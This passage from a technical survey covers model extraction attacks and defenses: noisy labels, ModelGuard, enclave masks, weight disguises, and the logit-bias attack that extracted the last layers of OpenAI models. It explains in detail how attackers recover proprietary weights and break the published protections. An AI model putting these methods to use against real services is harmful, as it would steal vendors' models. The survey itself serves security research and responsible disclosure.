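### Random labels near the decision boundary

Some defenses add noise only to the replies that seem most useful to an attacker. To copy a classifier, an attacker has to locate its decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes from one class to another. The boundary differentially private layer (BDPL), which Zheng and colleagues designed for two-class classifiers, randomizes the labels of inputs close to that boundary and leaves other labels unchanged. This is meant to make the replies near the boundary nearly indistinguishable, a form of differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much a random reply may reveal).

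*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives the settings of the original experiments, which protected logistic regression models and neural networks trained on two small public datasets. The noisy zone had a width parameter of 0.125, and inside it the layer flipped a label with probability 0.48. A single reply from the zone is therefore right only 52% of the time, but if the errors are independent, a majority vote over about 2,500 repeats is right about 98% of the time.

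The server can prevent this by storing its replies. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that without such storage the layer could not withstand a later extraction attack. Another survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), reports that a query-flooding attack broke BDPL, and this is probably the same attack. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) points out that even in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, the extraction rate could approach 90% with many queries.

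Storing replies doesn't hide the zone itself. Labels are reliable outside the zone and look random inside it, so an attacker who moves across it in small steps can find both edges. If the zone extends equally far on either side of the true boundary, the boundary is halfway between the edges.

### Learning theory for randomized labels

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a general result about noisy labels. They treat extraction as active learning, in which a learner chooses the inputs it wants labeled. Suppose a method can extract a two-class model with q exact labels and fails with probability at most δ. Now let the server give the wrong label with probability at most ρ. If ρ is below 1/2, an attacker can do the same job with

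8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries and a failure probability of at most 2δ.

The proof uses the same averaging argument, with a majority vote. The attacker sends each of the q queries r times and takes the most frequent label. The chance that this label is wrong falls exponentially with r. When r is 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ), that chance is at most δ/q for each query, so the chance of an error on any of the q queries is at most δ.

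The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that the error probability stays below 1/2 on every input, and that repeated replies have independent errors. Fixed noise violates the last assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

In practice the attack takes far fewer queries than the bound. With exact labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries to extract a 64-input linear classifier of handwritten digits to within 0.0001 of its true weight vector (scaled to length 1). When the server flipped 40% of the labels, they needed 36,546 queries, using a different algorithm that was designed for noise and was given the flip rate in advance. For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows about 2 million queries. At Amazon's price at the time, the noise raised the cost of the attack from $0.09 to $3.65, and it made the service nearly useless to everyone else.

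They also tested a defense by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that violates the second assumption. It answers each query with a slightly different linear classifier, drawn at random. The classifiers nearly always agree far from the boundary, but efficient extraction algorithms choose most of their queries close to it, where the reply is wrong about half the time. Both the majority vote and the algorithm designed for noise failed against this defense.

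A cruder method worked, in which the attacker has the server label random points on a sphere, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results, as in the earlier recovery of a weight row from 1-bit outputs. The errors are symmetric around the true direction, so they cancel. Reaching an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, and reaching 0.001 took about 10 million, or $1,000 at the same price. The attacker never has to repeat a point, so storing past replies and reusing them would not help. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still consider input-dependent noise the most promising direction for defenses, but suspect that real protection may reduce accuracy.

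Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about linear classifiers. As long as the server flips fewer than half of the labels at random, the attacker's error falls in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as with no defense.

### ModelGuard and the attacks that undo a perturbation

The best-tested perturbation defenses protect image classifiers that return a confidence score for every class, and they choose the perturbation deliberately rather than at random. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) leave out random perturbations because an attacker with unlimited queries could average them and would then face a deterministic defense.

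ModelGuard has two versions. Both keep the top class unchanged and limit the sum of the absolute changes to the scores. The limit was 1.0 in the main experiments, and the sum can never exceed 2.0. ModelGuard-W calculates the change within these limits that should mislead a copy the most. ModelGuard-S is a form of rounding for whole lists of scores. It keeps a growing list of reference replies for each class and returns the first one close enough to the true scores. If none is close enough, the true scores become a new reference.

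Always using the first match keeps the replies consistent. Tang and colleagues also tried returning the nearest reference, which can change as the list grows. When they sent 50,000 images twice to a classifier with 256 classes, 2,335 replies changed. Averaging the two versions of each changed reply reduced the mean distance to the true scores from 0.300 to 0.193.

An adaptive attacker tries to undo the perturbation before training the copy. In D-DAE, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker trains a neural network to do this, using pairs of clean and perturbed scores generated with their own small models. Tang and colleagues' Bayes attack uses a lookup table instead. The attacker runs the defense on many possible lists of scores, finds those that would have produced the observed reply, and takes their average.

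The table gives results for two classifiers, one for Caltech256's 256 object classes and one for CUB200's bird species. The classifiers themselves are 85.67% and 82.19% accurate. "Plain" means the attacker trained on the replies as received, and "best" is the most successful attack. MAD is an older defense meant to steer the copy's training in the wrong direction.

| Defense | Caltech256 copy: plain | Best | Highest fidelity | CUB200 copy: plain | Best | Highest fidelity |
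|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 83.00% | 87.94% | 71.28% | 71.28% | 79.67% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 82.80% | 87.78% | 49.90% | 71.16% | 78.86% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 80.83% | 85.00% | 32.14% | 67.69% | 73.85% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 75.17% | 79.05% | 52.97% | 55.56% | 59.27% |
| Labels only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 78.39% | 49.10% | 53.33% | 57.59% |

ModelGuard-W looks like by far the strongest defense until the attacker adapts, and then it loses most of its protection. ModelGuard-S does worse against plain training but loses little to adaptive attacks, because many different lists of scores lead to the same reply and the attacker can't tell which list produced it.

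In the best attacks on MAD and ModelGuard-W, Tang and colleagues kept the lookup table small by filling it with scores close to the true ones, which a real attacker would not know. D-DAE, which does not use the true scores this way, raised the accuracy of the Caltech256 copy from 66.20% to 80.16% against MAD, but did worse than plain training against ModelGuard-W. The figures for ModelGuard-W are therefore better read as what a very well-informed attacker could achieve.

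None of the defenses in the table reduces the classifier's accuracy, since the top class stays the same. But they can harm users who need the confidence scores, for example to detect images unlike anything the classifier was trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this detection scored 0.8 or higher with ModelGuard-S when the limit on changes was 0.75 or less. With labels only, it drops to 0.5. This is the main advantage of ModelGuard-S over a label-only response, since the two protect about equally well against copying. For a classifier with just ten classes, even ModelGuard-S reduced the best copy's accuracy only from 87.86% to 85.36%.

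Later work gives more attention to adaptive attacks. *QUEEN* (2024), another defense that perturbs confidence scores, names D-DAE and the Bayes attack as its greatest threats and includes both in its tests. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests adaptive attacks on language models that return only text. The attackers paraphrase the protected replies, or translate them into French and back, before training on them. This rewriting may also remove information the copy needs.

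### From final outputs to activations

BDPL, ModelGuard and the defenses in *Model Privacy* all perturb a model's final output. Their designs don't carry over easily to the activations that leave a shielded block, because activations have no top class to preserve and the next layer needs thousands of numbers to be roughly right.

The experiments with ModelGuard measured the copy's accuracy and fidelity, not the error in its weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did measure weight error, but only for linear classifiers that return labels. The regression formula is therefore the best available estimate of weight error for a shielded linear layer with noisy outputs, with the same reservations about correlated inputs as for rounding. Noise on activations can also hide the user's data from whoever runs the outside processor. Showing that the data can't be reconstructed is not evidence that the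 weights are safe, because an attacker trying to steal the weights already knows the inputs.

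## Masks that the enclave adds and later removes

A mask, unlike a perturbation, leaves the user's result exact because the enclave removes the mask's effect. But calculating that effect takes a lot of computation, and the usual shortcut gives the masks a pattern that an attacker can learn in minutes.

### Mask, offload, restore

Let a be an activation inside the enclave, W a weight matrix on the GPU and m a random vector. (Activations are rows here, so the weights stand on the right.) The exchange has three steps:

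1. The enclave sends a + m to the GPU.
2. The GPU computes (a + m)W, which equals aW + mW.
3. The enclave subtracts mW and keeps aW.

This works because the layer is linear, and it would fail for an activation function.

How well the mask hides a depends on the arithmetic. With ordinary decimal numbers, a very large sum makes it more likely that a is large. Designers therefore round everything to whole numbers and calculate in a finite field, where counting starts again at 0 after p − 1 for some large prime p. Suppose p is 7 and a is 3. If m is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6, then so is a + m, and the same is true for any other a. The GPU's owner therefore learns nothing about a from the sum. Repeating the query doesn't help, because every repeat gets a new mask.

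The mask hides the activation but not the weights. The GPU has to hold W in some form to multiply by it, so the vendor must disguise W separately. TransLinkGuard, a 2024 system for language models on customers' devices, shuffles the rows and columns of the weight matrices and keeps the secret permutations in the enclave.

The mask matters at the last matrix of each feed-forward block. The attacker can read the activation a in its normal order there, and the enclave has to rearrange it into a secret order ρ to match the shuffled weights. If the enclave only rearranged the values, the attacker could compare the two versions and work out ρ, which protects the weights. The enclave therefore adds a mask m first and sends (a + m)ρ to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by the shuffled weights ρᵀW, which cancels the rearrangement, and the enclave subtracts mW from the result.

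### The cost of a fresh mask

To compute mW for a new mask m, the enclave must do a multiplication the same size as the one it offloads. In LLaMA-3 8B, W has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns and takes 224 MB as 32-bit integers. Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds of enclave computation per layer, which adds up to over 2 seconds per token in a model with 32 layers. For Llama 3.1 405B, they report nearly a second per layer.

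The shortcut is to do the multiplications in advance. At startup the enclave stores K random vectors n₁, …, n_K and their effects n₁W, …, n_KW. For each query it draws new random coefficients α₁, …, α_K and uses

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K, with effect mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW).

The table compares the two methods for LLaMA-3 8B. The first two rows assume ten stored vectors.

| | Fresh masks | Masks mixed from stored vectors |
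|---|---|---|
| Enclave memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Enclave computation per layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, batch of 8 | 0.5 | 18.6 |

Saini and colleagues' enclave code used a single processor thread, so a better implementation of fresh masks would narrow the gap. But the enclave would still have to repeat the whole multiplication, so it could compute aW itself instead.

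The masks cost the user speed but no accuracy. LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on the math problems in GSM8K with and without the shielding.

With 128 MB of memory, the enclave can store only about 56 vectors per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, and storing that many would leave no memory for its other work.

### Learning the stored masks

Suppose that activations have three values and the enclave stores two vectors. In the shuffled order that the attacker sees, they are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). Every mask then has the form

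α(1, 0, 2) + β(0, 1, 3) = (α, β, 2α + 3β).

A single mask looks random, but its third value is always twice the first plus three times the second, so all the masks lie in one plane.

The attacker sends (0, 0, 0) twice and gets back two bare masks, say (4, 1, 11) and (2, 5, 19). These two vectors determine the plane, so the attacker can work out that every mask satisfies 2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = 0. The attacker then computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ for each later reply, and the mask contributes zero to the result.

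Next the attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (3, 2, 13). The formula gives 6 + 6 − 13 = −1. It would give 2 if the enclave had moved the 1 to the first position, 3 for the second and −1 for the third, so the enclave moves the first value to the third position. The attacker then sends (0, 1, 0), gets (2, 6, 20) and computes 4 + 18 − 20 = 2, so the second value moves to the first position. The third value must move to the second position, so the attacker now knows the whole secret order. The same steps work modulo a prime.

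In LLaMA-3 8B the activation has 14,336 values. With ten stored vectors, the masks satisfy 14,326 independent equations of this kind instead of one. The attacker needs ten queries with zeros and then one query for each position. Saini and colleagues found that the attack was useless with fewer zero queries than stored vectors and succeeded every time once the two numbers were equal. With the prime they used, 2³¹ − 1, the chance that ten random masks are linearly dependent is about one in two billion.

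An attacker who knows ρ can put the rows of W back in order, find the order that the next layer uses, and continue through the model. The table shows how long it takes to recover one layer's secret order.

| Model | Values in the activation | Queries | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
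| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At these rates, recovering the layers on one processor thread would take about 3.3 hours for LLaMA-3 8B, which has 32, and just under nine days for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. The recovered LLaMA-3 8B was as accurate as the original and produced 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it didn't have to wait for the enclave.

Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors for each query does not help. If the enclave in the small example used only one of its two vectors per query, the masks would be (α, 0, 2α) or (0, β, 3β), and both satisfy the same equation. The attacker only needs to collect more samples until every stored vector has appeared. In Saini and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate still rose to 100%.

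Storing more vectors doesn't help much either. Each extra vector removes only one equation, so even 56 vectors would leave the attacker with 14,280 equations, and the attack time grew only in proportion to K. The attacker doesn't need to know K in advance, because the number of independent masks among the replies stops growing when it reaches K.

An attacker can get around an enclave that refuses to answer repeated zeros by sending any ordinary activation several times and subtracting one reply from another. The activation cancels, leaving the difference between two masks, which lies in the same plane as the masks. A cap on queries would be a more serious obstacle, because the attack takes thousands of queries per layer.

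### What ran on real hardware

Saini and colleagues measured the speed of the two masking methods on a server with a real SGX enclave and an NVIDIA A100 GPU. They ran the attacks against simulations of the protocols, so the 6.2 minutes is the time to break a simulation rather than a working device. Their attack exploits the algebra of the protocol and assumes a perfect enclave, so the simulation is a fair test of whether the attack works. It is weaker evidence of how long the attack would take on a device, where the time would also depend on how fast the enclave responds.

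The designers of some systems explicitly describe storing masks. Saini and colleagues assumed stored masks in the TransLinkGuard-like system they attacked, arguing that TransLinkGuard's design would need them to run large models at a usable speed.

Fresh masks would stop this attack, but they might not protect TransLinkGuard. As Saini and colleagues describe the design, the attacker can read a before it enters the enclave and the restored result, with its columns in another secret order, after it leaves. The layer in between is linear, so ordinary regression with 14,336 queries would give W with its columns shuffled. The GPU already holds W with its rows shuffled. Sorting the numbers within each row of both versions would let the attacker match the rows, which reveals ρ whatever the masks are. This shortcut follows from the description of the protocol, but Saini and colleagues did not test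 it.

### The stored test vectors of Soter and TSQP

The tampering checks in Soter (2022) and in TSQP (2025), another system for shielded inference, also use stored vectors. Soter's enclave keeps ten test inputs and the correct output for each. At every inference, it combines the ten inputs using random coefficients, inserts the result among the real activations, and compares the GPU's output with the same combination of the stored outputs.

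An attacker who wants to tamper has to tell the test vectors from the real ones, but can't isolate them by sending zeros. Saini and colleagues instead record two groups of slightly more than ten inferences each, on unrelated inputs. The real activations in the two groups should share no direction, but the test vectors in both come from the same ten-dimensional subspace. The attacker finds that subspace by solving for the vectors that lie in the span of both groups, and can then recognize every test vector.

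The simulation drew its activations at random from a normal distribution. Real activations may be harder for the attacker to work with. For example, many language models put the same token at the start of every prompt. That token's activations would appear in both groups, so the attacker would have to remove them first.

This attack yields no weights by itself, but it defeats a check that might otherwise stop an attacker from choosing the enclave's inputs.

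### Ways to make fresh masks cheaper

A trusted server could calculate the effects of single-use masks and send them to the device in batches. If the enclave generates the masks from a short secret seed, the server would send 4,096 numbers per layer for each token of LLaMA-3 8B, or about 0.5 MB per token in total. Saini and colleagues mention using a server but note that a model on a phone would then depend on the network. Amulet can prepare masks while the device is idle, but this works only until the prepared masks run out.

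*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stored table without confining the masks to a plane. Its table contains more vectors than the activation has values. For each query, the trusted side picks a few of these vectors at random and combines them with random coefficients to make the mask. This resembles the random subsets that failed with ten stored vectors, but here the vectors span the whole space, so no linear equation holds for every mask. The masks are not truly uniform, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, a form of learning parity with noise, no efficient method can tell them from uniform random vectors.

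Each mask mixes only a few vectors, so its effect is fast to calculate. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, the trusted side needed 7.27 milliseconds, including the time to check the server's answer, compared with 135.12 milliseconds to do the multiplication itself.

Merbaum and colleagues call storage a key bottleneck. The table of effects is larger than the weight matrix, so it won't fit in a phone's enclave if the matrix doesn't. Maverick is mainly a method for hiding a user's input to a public model. An appendix extends it to secret weights by adding to them a random-looking matrix that the owner can multiply by quickly with a secret shortcut, but the published speeds for whole language models are for public weights.

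Reusing structure to save computation remains risky. *Slalom at the Carnival* proposed a scheme for generating masks efficiently, but Merbaum and colleagues show that one version of it can leak linear information about the input it is supposed to hide.

### Disguising the weights on the GPU

The enclave must mask the offloaded weights in a way that it can undo with little computation. Zhou and colleagues show that seven published schemes combine four operations: shuffling the columns of the matrix, multiplying each column by a secret number, changing a small share of the entries (a sparse mask), and adding a matrix whose columns are all mixtures of the same few vectors (a low-rank mask). None of these hides a column's direction very well. Shuffling only moves the column, and scaling by 2 turns (3, 4) into (6, 8), which points the same way. A sparse mask leaves most entries unchanged. A low-rank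 mask, like masks mixed from stored vectors, disturbs each column only within one small subspace.

The direction of the disguised vectors is a useful clue because many vendors fine-tune a public model, which changes its weights only slightly. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presented ArrowMatch, an attack that pairs the disguised vectors with the public model's vectors that point the same way. It broke all five schemes tested and recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) described a similar attack that also uses the public model to undo a shuffle. It estimates the scaling from the variance of the weights and finds sparsely masked entries by looking for unusual gradients while training on a small dataset.

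Both teams proposed a replacement. ArrowCloak, from the ArrowMatch team, adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column before shuffling. LoRO, from Xiong and colleagues, uses low-rank masks built for all layers from a few reused components. It made inference only 1.49 times slower, and the team reported that their own attack did about as well against it as an attacker without the weights.

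Researchers soon broke both replacements. Liu and colleagues found that ArrowCloak's secret vector is present in every column, so a standard matrix decomposition reveals it as the dominant direction. After removing it, they matched 99.92 to 100% of the columns to the public model without sending any queries. Using more secret vectors weakens this attack. With 512 of them in BERT-base, a small language model, the researchers still matched 99.98% of the columns, but the copy agreed with the original on only 48.05% of inputs in a two-class task, which is no better than guessing. But the enclave has to store and correct for all those vectors, which uses up much of the saving that justified the scheme.

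Collapse, an attack Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, covers all four operations at once. Many schemes change their secret shuffles and masks every few rounds so that the attacker can't study one set for long. But each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. Collapse lines up the columns of four versions and compares them to separate the low-rank masks from the weights. It then uses the public model to restore the order and scale of the columns, and fine-tunes the copy on at most 1% of the original amount of training data. This last stage would be much harder if the vendor had trained its model from scratch, though comparing the versions doesn't require a public model.

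Across ten combinations of model and task, the attacker's copies averaged about 90% accuracy against every mask tested, including ArrowCloak and LoRO. An attacker with the exact weights reached 91.11%, and one with only the public model and the same small dataset reached 62.51%.

Zhou and colleagues also designed a new disguise that mixes several columns together and several rows together. It reduced Collapse to an average of 62.23%. They caution that they tested it only against the existing attack, not one adapted to it, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. For one small model on a sentiment task, however, the copy scored 66.94%, compared with 51.17% without the disguised weights, so the weights may still have helped the attacker there.

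*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also mixes vectors, and it reduces traffic across the enclave boundary. Its disguise combines repeated shuffles with Householder matrices, which are reflections that blend several vectors together. The transformed values pass through consecutive disguised layers without returning to the enclave after each one, which made SLIM up to 13.8 times faster than earlier disguises. Mixing removes the weakness that ArrowMatch exploits, because no disguised column is a copy of a single original one. But reflections preserve lengths and angles, and an adapted attack could start by looking for these. Zhou and colleagues did not attack SLIM.

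## Restricting logits in production language models

Most of the attacks so far ran on models the researchers controlled. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked commercial OpenAI models with the company's permission. They extracted the last layer of two of them for under $20.

Customers use such a model through an application programming interface (API), which takes text and returns text. At the time, OpenAI's API also returned log probabilities for the five most likely next tokens. A token's log probability is its logit minus a value shared by all tokens. Users could also set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the API added to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Logit bias has legitimate uses, such as banning a word.

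### The rank argument

The last layer of a language model multiplies a hidden vector of a few thousand numbers by a matrix W with one row per token, often 100,000 rows or more. The logits are therefore a linear function of a much shorter vector. The example below has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The hidden vector is (1, 2) for the first prompt, (3, 1) for the second and (2, −1) for the third.

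| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the logits and notices that the third list is the second minus the first. Every further prompt also gives a weighted sum of the first two lists, because two numbers determine all four logits. The matrix of logits has rank 2, so the hidden width is 2.

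The first two lists, used as columns, also form a copy of the layer, with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Given the hidden vector (−1, 1), this copy produces the third list exactly. The copy equals W multiplied by an invertible matrix G with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The attacker can't find G, because any other invertible matrix would give the same logits with correspondingly changed hidden vectors.

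Real logits contain rounding errors, so the attacker computes singular values, which measure how much the lists of logits vary in each independent direction. The attacker then estimates the model's width by counting the singular values before the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and found the width to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the other 11 directions were too weak to detect at the model's usual precision.

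### What the extraction cost

To get a full list of logits from an API that shows five log probabilities, the attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens. These appear in the top five beside the token R that was likeliest without any bias. If y is a reported log probability and z a logit, then

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Each query gives four logits relative to R, so 25,000 queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The queries don't reveal the constant shared by all the logits, but that constant doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

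| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries and cost to find the width | Queries and cost to extract the layer | Error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | under 20 million, $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | under 40 million, $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million, $2 | $12 (estimate) | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million, $200 | under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) | – |
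| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million, $800 | under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) | – |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the true weights, with G chosen to minimize it. In the tests on open models, a randomly initialized matrix had an error of about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times larger than that of the extracted matrices. Using the true weights to choose G lowers the error, but this can't explain the match, because each column of W gives one equation per token and only 1,024 or 2,048 unknowns.

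The attack recovers only the last layer, which is a small part of the model. In LLaMA-3-8B, that would be about 525 million of 8 billion weights, or 7%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack through the nonlinear layers below it.

### Rounding, noise and decoys

Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on LLaMA-7B quantized to 8 and 4 bits, and recovered the same width with the same number of queries as at 16 bits. They also simulated adding noise, fixed for each prompt, to the logits. More noise made the recovered layer less accurate and the model's outputs less useful. They call these experiments preliminary.

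*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) measured the effect of noise on a toy model with a hidden width of 64 and logits of typical size 1. The attack found the right width at every noise level from 0.0001 to 1, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 to 0.036.

A provider can hide a model's width by adding decoy columns to its last layer. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small and fed the extra columns random numbers. The weights in these columns were too small to affect the predictions much, but they made the model appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This protects the width better than the weights, since the extracted matrix still contains the true columns, mixed with 256 false ones.

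The provider could stop the attack by changing the architecture, adding a nonlinearity and a final layer whose input is wider than the vocabulary, so that the logits no longer lie in a lower-dimensional space. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would need more than 10 billion weights, more than all of LLaMA-3-8B.

### Limiting queries and removing features

The attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the hidden width, so Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased queries per prompt. At five logits per query, a limit of 819 would hide widths above about 4,096. The limit must not depend on the true width, or it would reveal it. The provider would also have to pool all users' queries, because an attacker can open many accounts. Pooling them creates a privacy risk.

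They also suggested replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. This is safe only if the list is short or the API returns no log probabilities. With a long list, an attacker could leave R available, ban the other tokens already seen, and read the log probabilities of the next four, repeating this to cover the whole vocabulary.

OpenAI and Google restricted the combined use of logit bias and log probabilities. In a post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team says it notified the providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, by stopping logit bias from affecting the reported log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its API was not vulnerable.

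The attack remained possible because the bias still affected which token the model chose. With randomness turned off, the model returns the token with the highest logit. The attacker raises another token's bias until the model returns that token instead, and the bias at which the output changes equals the gap between the two logits. A binary search finds this point, and carefully chosen biases let the attacker run this search on many tokens at once.

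| What the API returns besides the chosen token | Best precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities, affected by the bias | 23 bits | 0.25 |
| Top log probability, affected by the bias | 6.1 bits | 1 |
| Nothing | 18 bits | 3.7 |

After the change, an attacker needed about 15 times as many queries to recover each logit. Each reply contains only one of about 300 biased tokens, which limits how much the attacker can learn from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that their best search used at most about one more query per logit than the minimum.

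### The same leak found independently

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the leak at about the same time and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 lists of log probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which implied a width in that range. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that about 500 corrupted replies had inflated the estimate. Carlini and colleagues knew the true width but had agreed not to publish it, so the guess remains unconfirmed.

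At their prices, collecting enough lists to extract the layer from a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would cost $512 with log probabilities. The best search without log probabilities would cost about $7,600 at the same price per call. Finlayson and colleagues give $16,384 for a simpler search that handles one token at a time, but they seem to have used a base-10 logarithm to count the steps. Halving the interval each time takes about 27 steps per token instead of 8, which would raise the cost to about $54,000.

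A well-funded competitor could afford the attack either way. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability, but Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers needn't alter their APIs. They saw the leak as a useful feature because customers can use it to check whether a provider has quietly changed its model.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later research has narrowed the ambiguity in the extracted layer. Most language models normalize the hidden vector just before the last layer, which puts it on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who fits that ellipsoid knows W up to a rotation, rather than only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix. Carlini and colleagues had described this method but found it too slow for large models.

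In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated the cost of the data needed to fit a model's ellipsoid at OpenAI's September 2025 rates. The data would cost $1,056 for babbage-002, $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and about $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The computing time for the fit grows with the sixth power of the model's width and, by a rough extrapolation, would reach thousands of years for the largest model.

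Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the constant that log probabilities leave out. Computers store large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so when the API adds a bias to a logit, the rounding depends on the logit's actual size. They used the tokens the API returned to extract the complete 512-by-64 last layer of a tiny language model, up to an invertible matrix, with a relative error of about 0.000004. This took 1.37 million token choices over 96 inputs.

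The researchers ran the attack on their own servers and did not test any commercial service. Subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias prevents this leak, but it still exposes the differences between logits, which are all an attacker needs to reproduce the model's probabilities. Measuring those differences accounted for about 98% of the token choices.

Khilar studied a matrix before the last layer of a toy network whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 directions. Of the matrix's 2,048 weights, 1,792 could change without affecting any output. As with regression, an attacker can't use the outputs to recover weights that the inputs never exercise.

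### What the interfaces return now

OpenAI's restrictions depend on the model. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, some models, particularly newer reasoning models, may not support every parameter. In August 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it offers on Azure listed log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message the API returns when someone requests log probabilities from the GPT-5 series. It is unclear whether OpenAI withheld these features for security.

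Some models still return scores. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that accepts a logit bias and returns the top log probability, which is enough for the binary search. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models return scores for the 20 most likely tokens. Without a logit bias, an attacker can't choose which tokens are scored, and the rank argument needs far more than 20 scores per prompt.

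The cost of this attack on a model with neither feature is unknown. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full logits from an API that does not offer logit bias. An attacker can still train a copy on text the model generates.

### An enclave that returns scores

An enclave that shields a language model's last layers but returns all the logits makes the attack much easier than any of these APIs did. For a width of 4,096, the attacker needs the logits for slightly more than 4,096 generated tokens, compared with about 102 million queries when each returns four logits. If the enclave holds only the last linear layer, the attacker also sees the hidden vectors and can find W itself by regression.

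If the shielded block contains more layers, the attacker learns W and the hidden vectors up to the same invertible matrix, so the last layer no longer hides the output of the layers before it. An owner who can write tensors directly into the block can also test directions that ordinary prompts never reach, so Khilar's hidden weights might not stay hidden.

The rank argument doesn't work for a classifier with few classes. With ten classes, a matrix of logit vectors has rank at most 10, so it can't reveal a hidden width of 512 or a 512-column weight matrix.

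The enclave could choose the next token itself and return only that. It should then refuse a logit bias from outside, which would cost honest users some control over the text. Vendors also need to check the software they put inside, because vLLM, a popular program for serving models, can expose any number of logits, according to *What do your logits know?*

A hosted provider has defenses that a vendor lacks when its model runs in an enclave on a customer's laptop. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs for every customer at once, and they can charge for queries, monitor accounts and close them. The laptop's owner pays only for electricity and may be able to refuse an update. Any limit on the owner's queries has to work inside the enclave, without help from the vendor's servers.

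## Recovering weights from labels alone

The label a network returns changes exactly where its two highest logits are equal. An attacker can locate this boundary very precisely, and its shape depends on the network's weights. Researchers have used it to recover small ReLU networks, with billions of queries. Researchers had long regarded label-only responses as a defense against weight recovery, and *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cites four earlier papers that describe them as one.

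### Bends in the decision boundary

The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels and uses binary search to find a point between them on the decision boundary, where the label changes. Fifty queries are enough to locate this point to nearly the precision limit of 64-bit arithmetic.

A ReLU network is linear between critical points, the inputs where a neuron switches on or off. Its decision boundary is therefore flat between critical points and usually bends at those that lie on it. Most critical points lie off the boundary, where an attacker who sees only labels can't detect them, so the attack follows the boundary and collects the bends.

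### A network with two inputs

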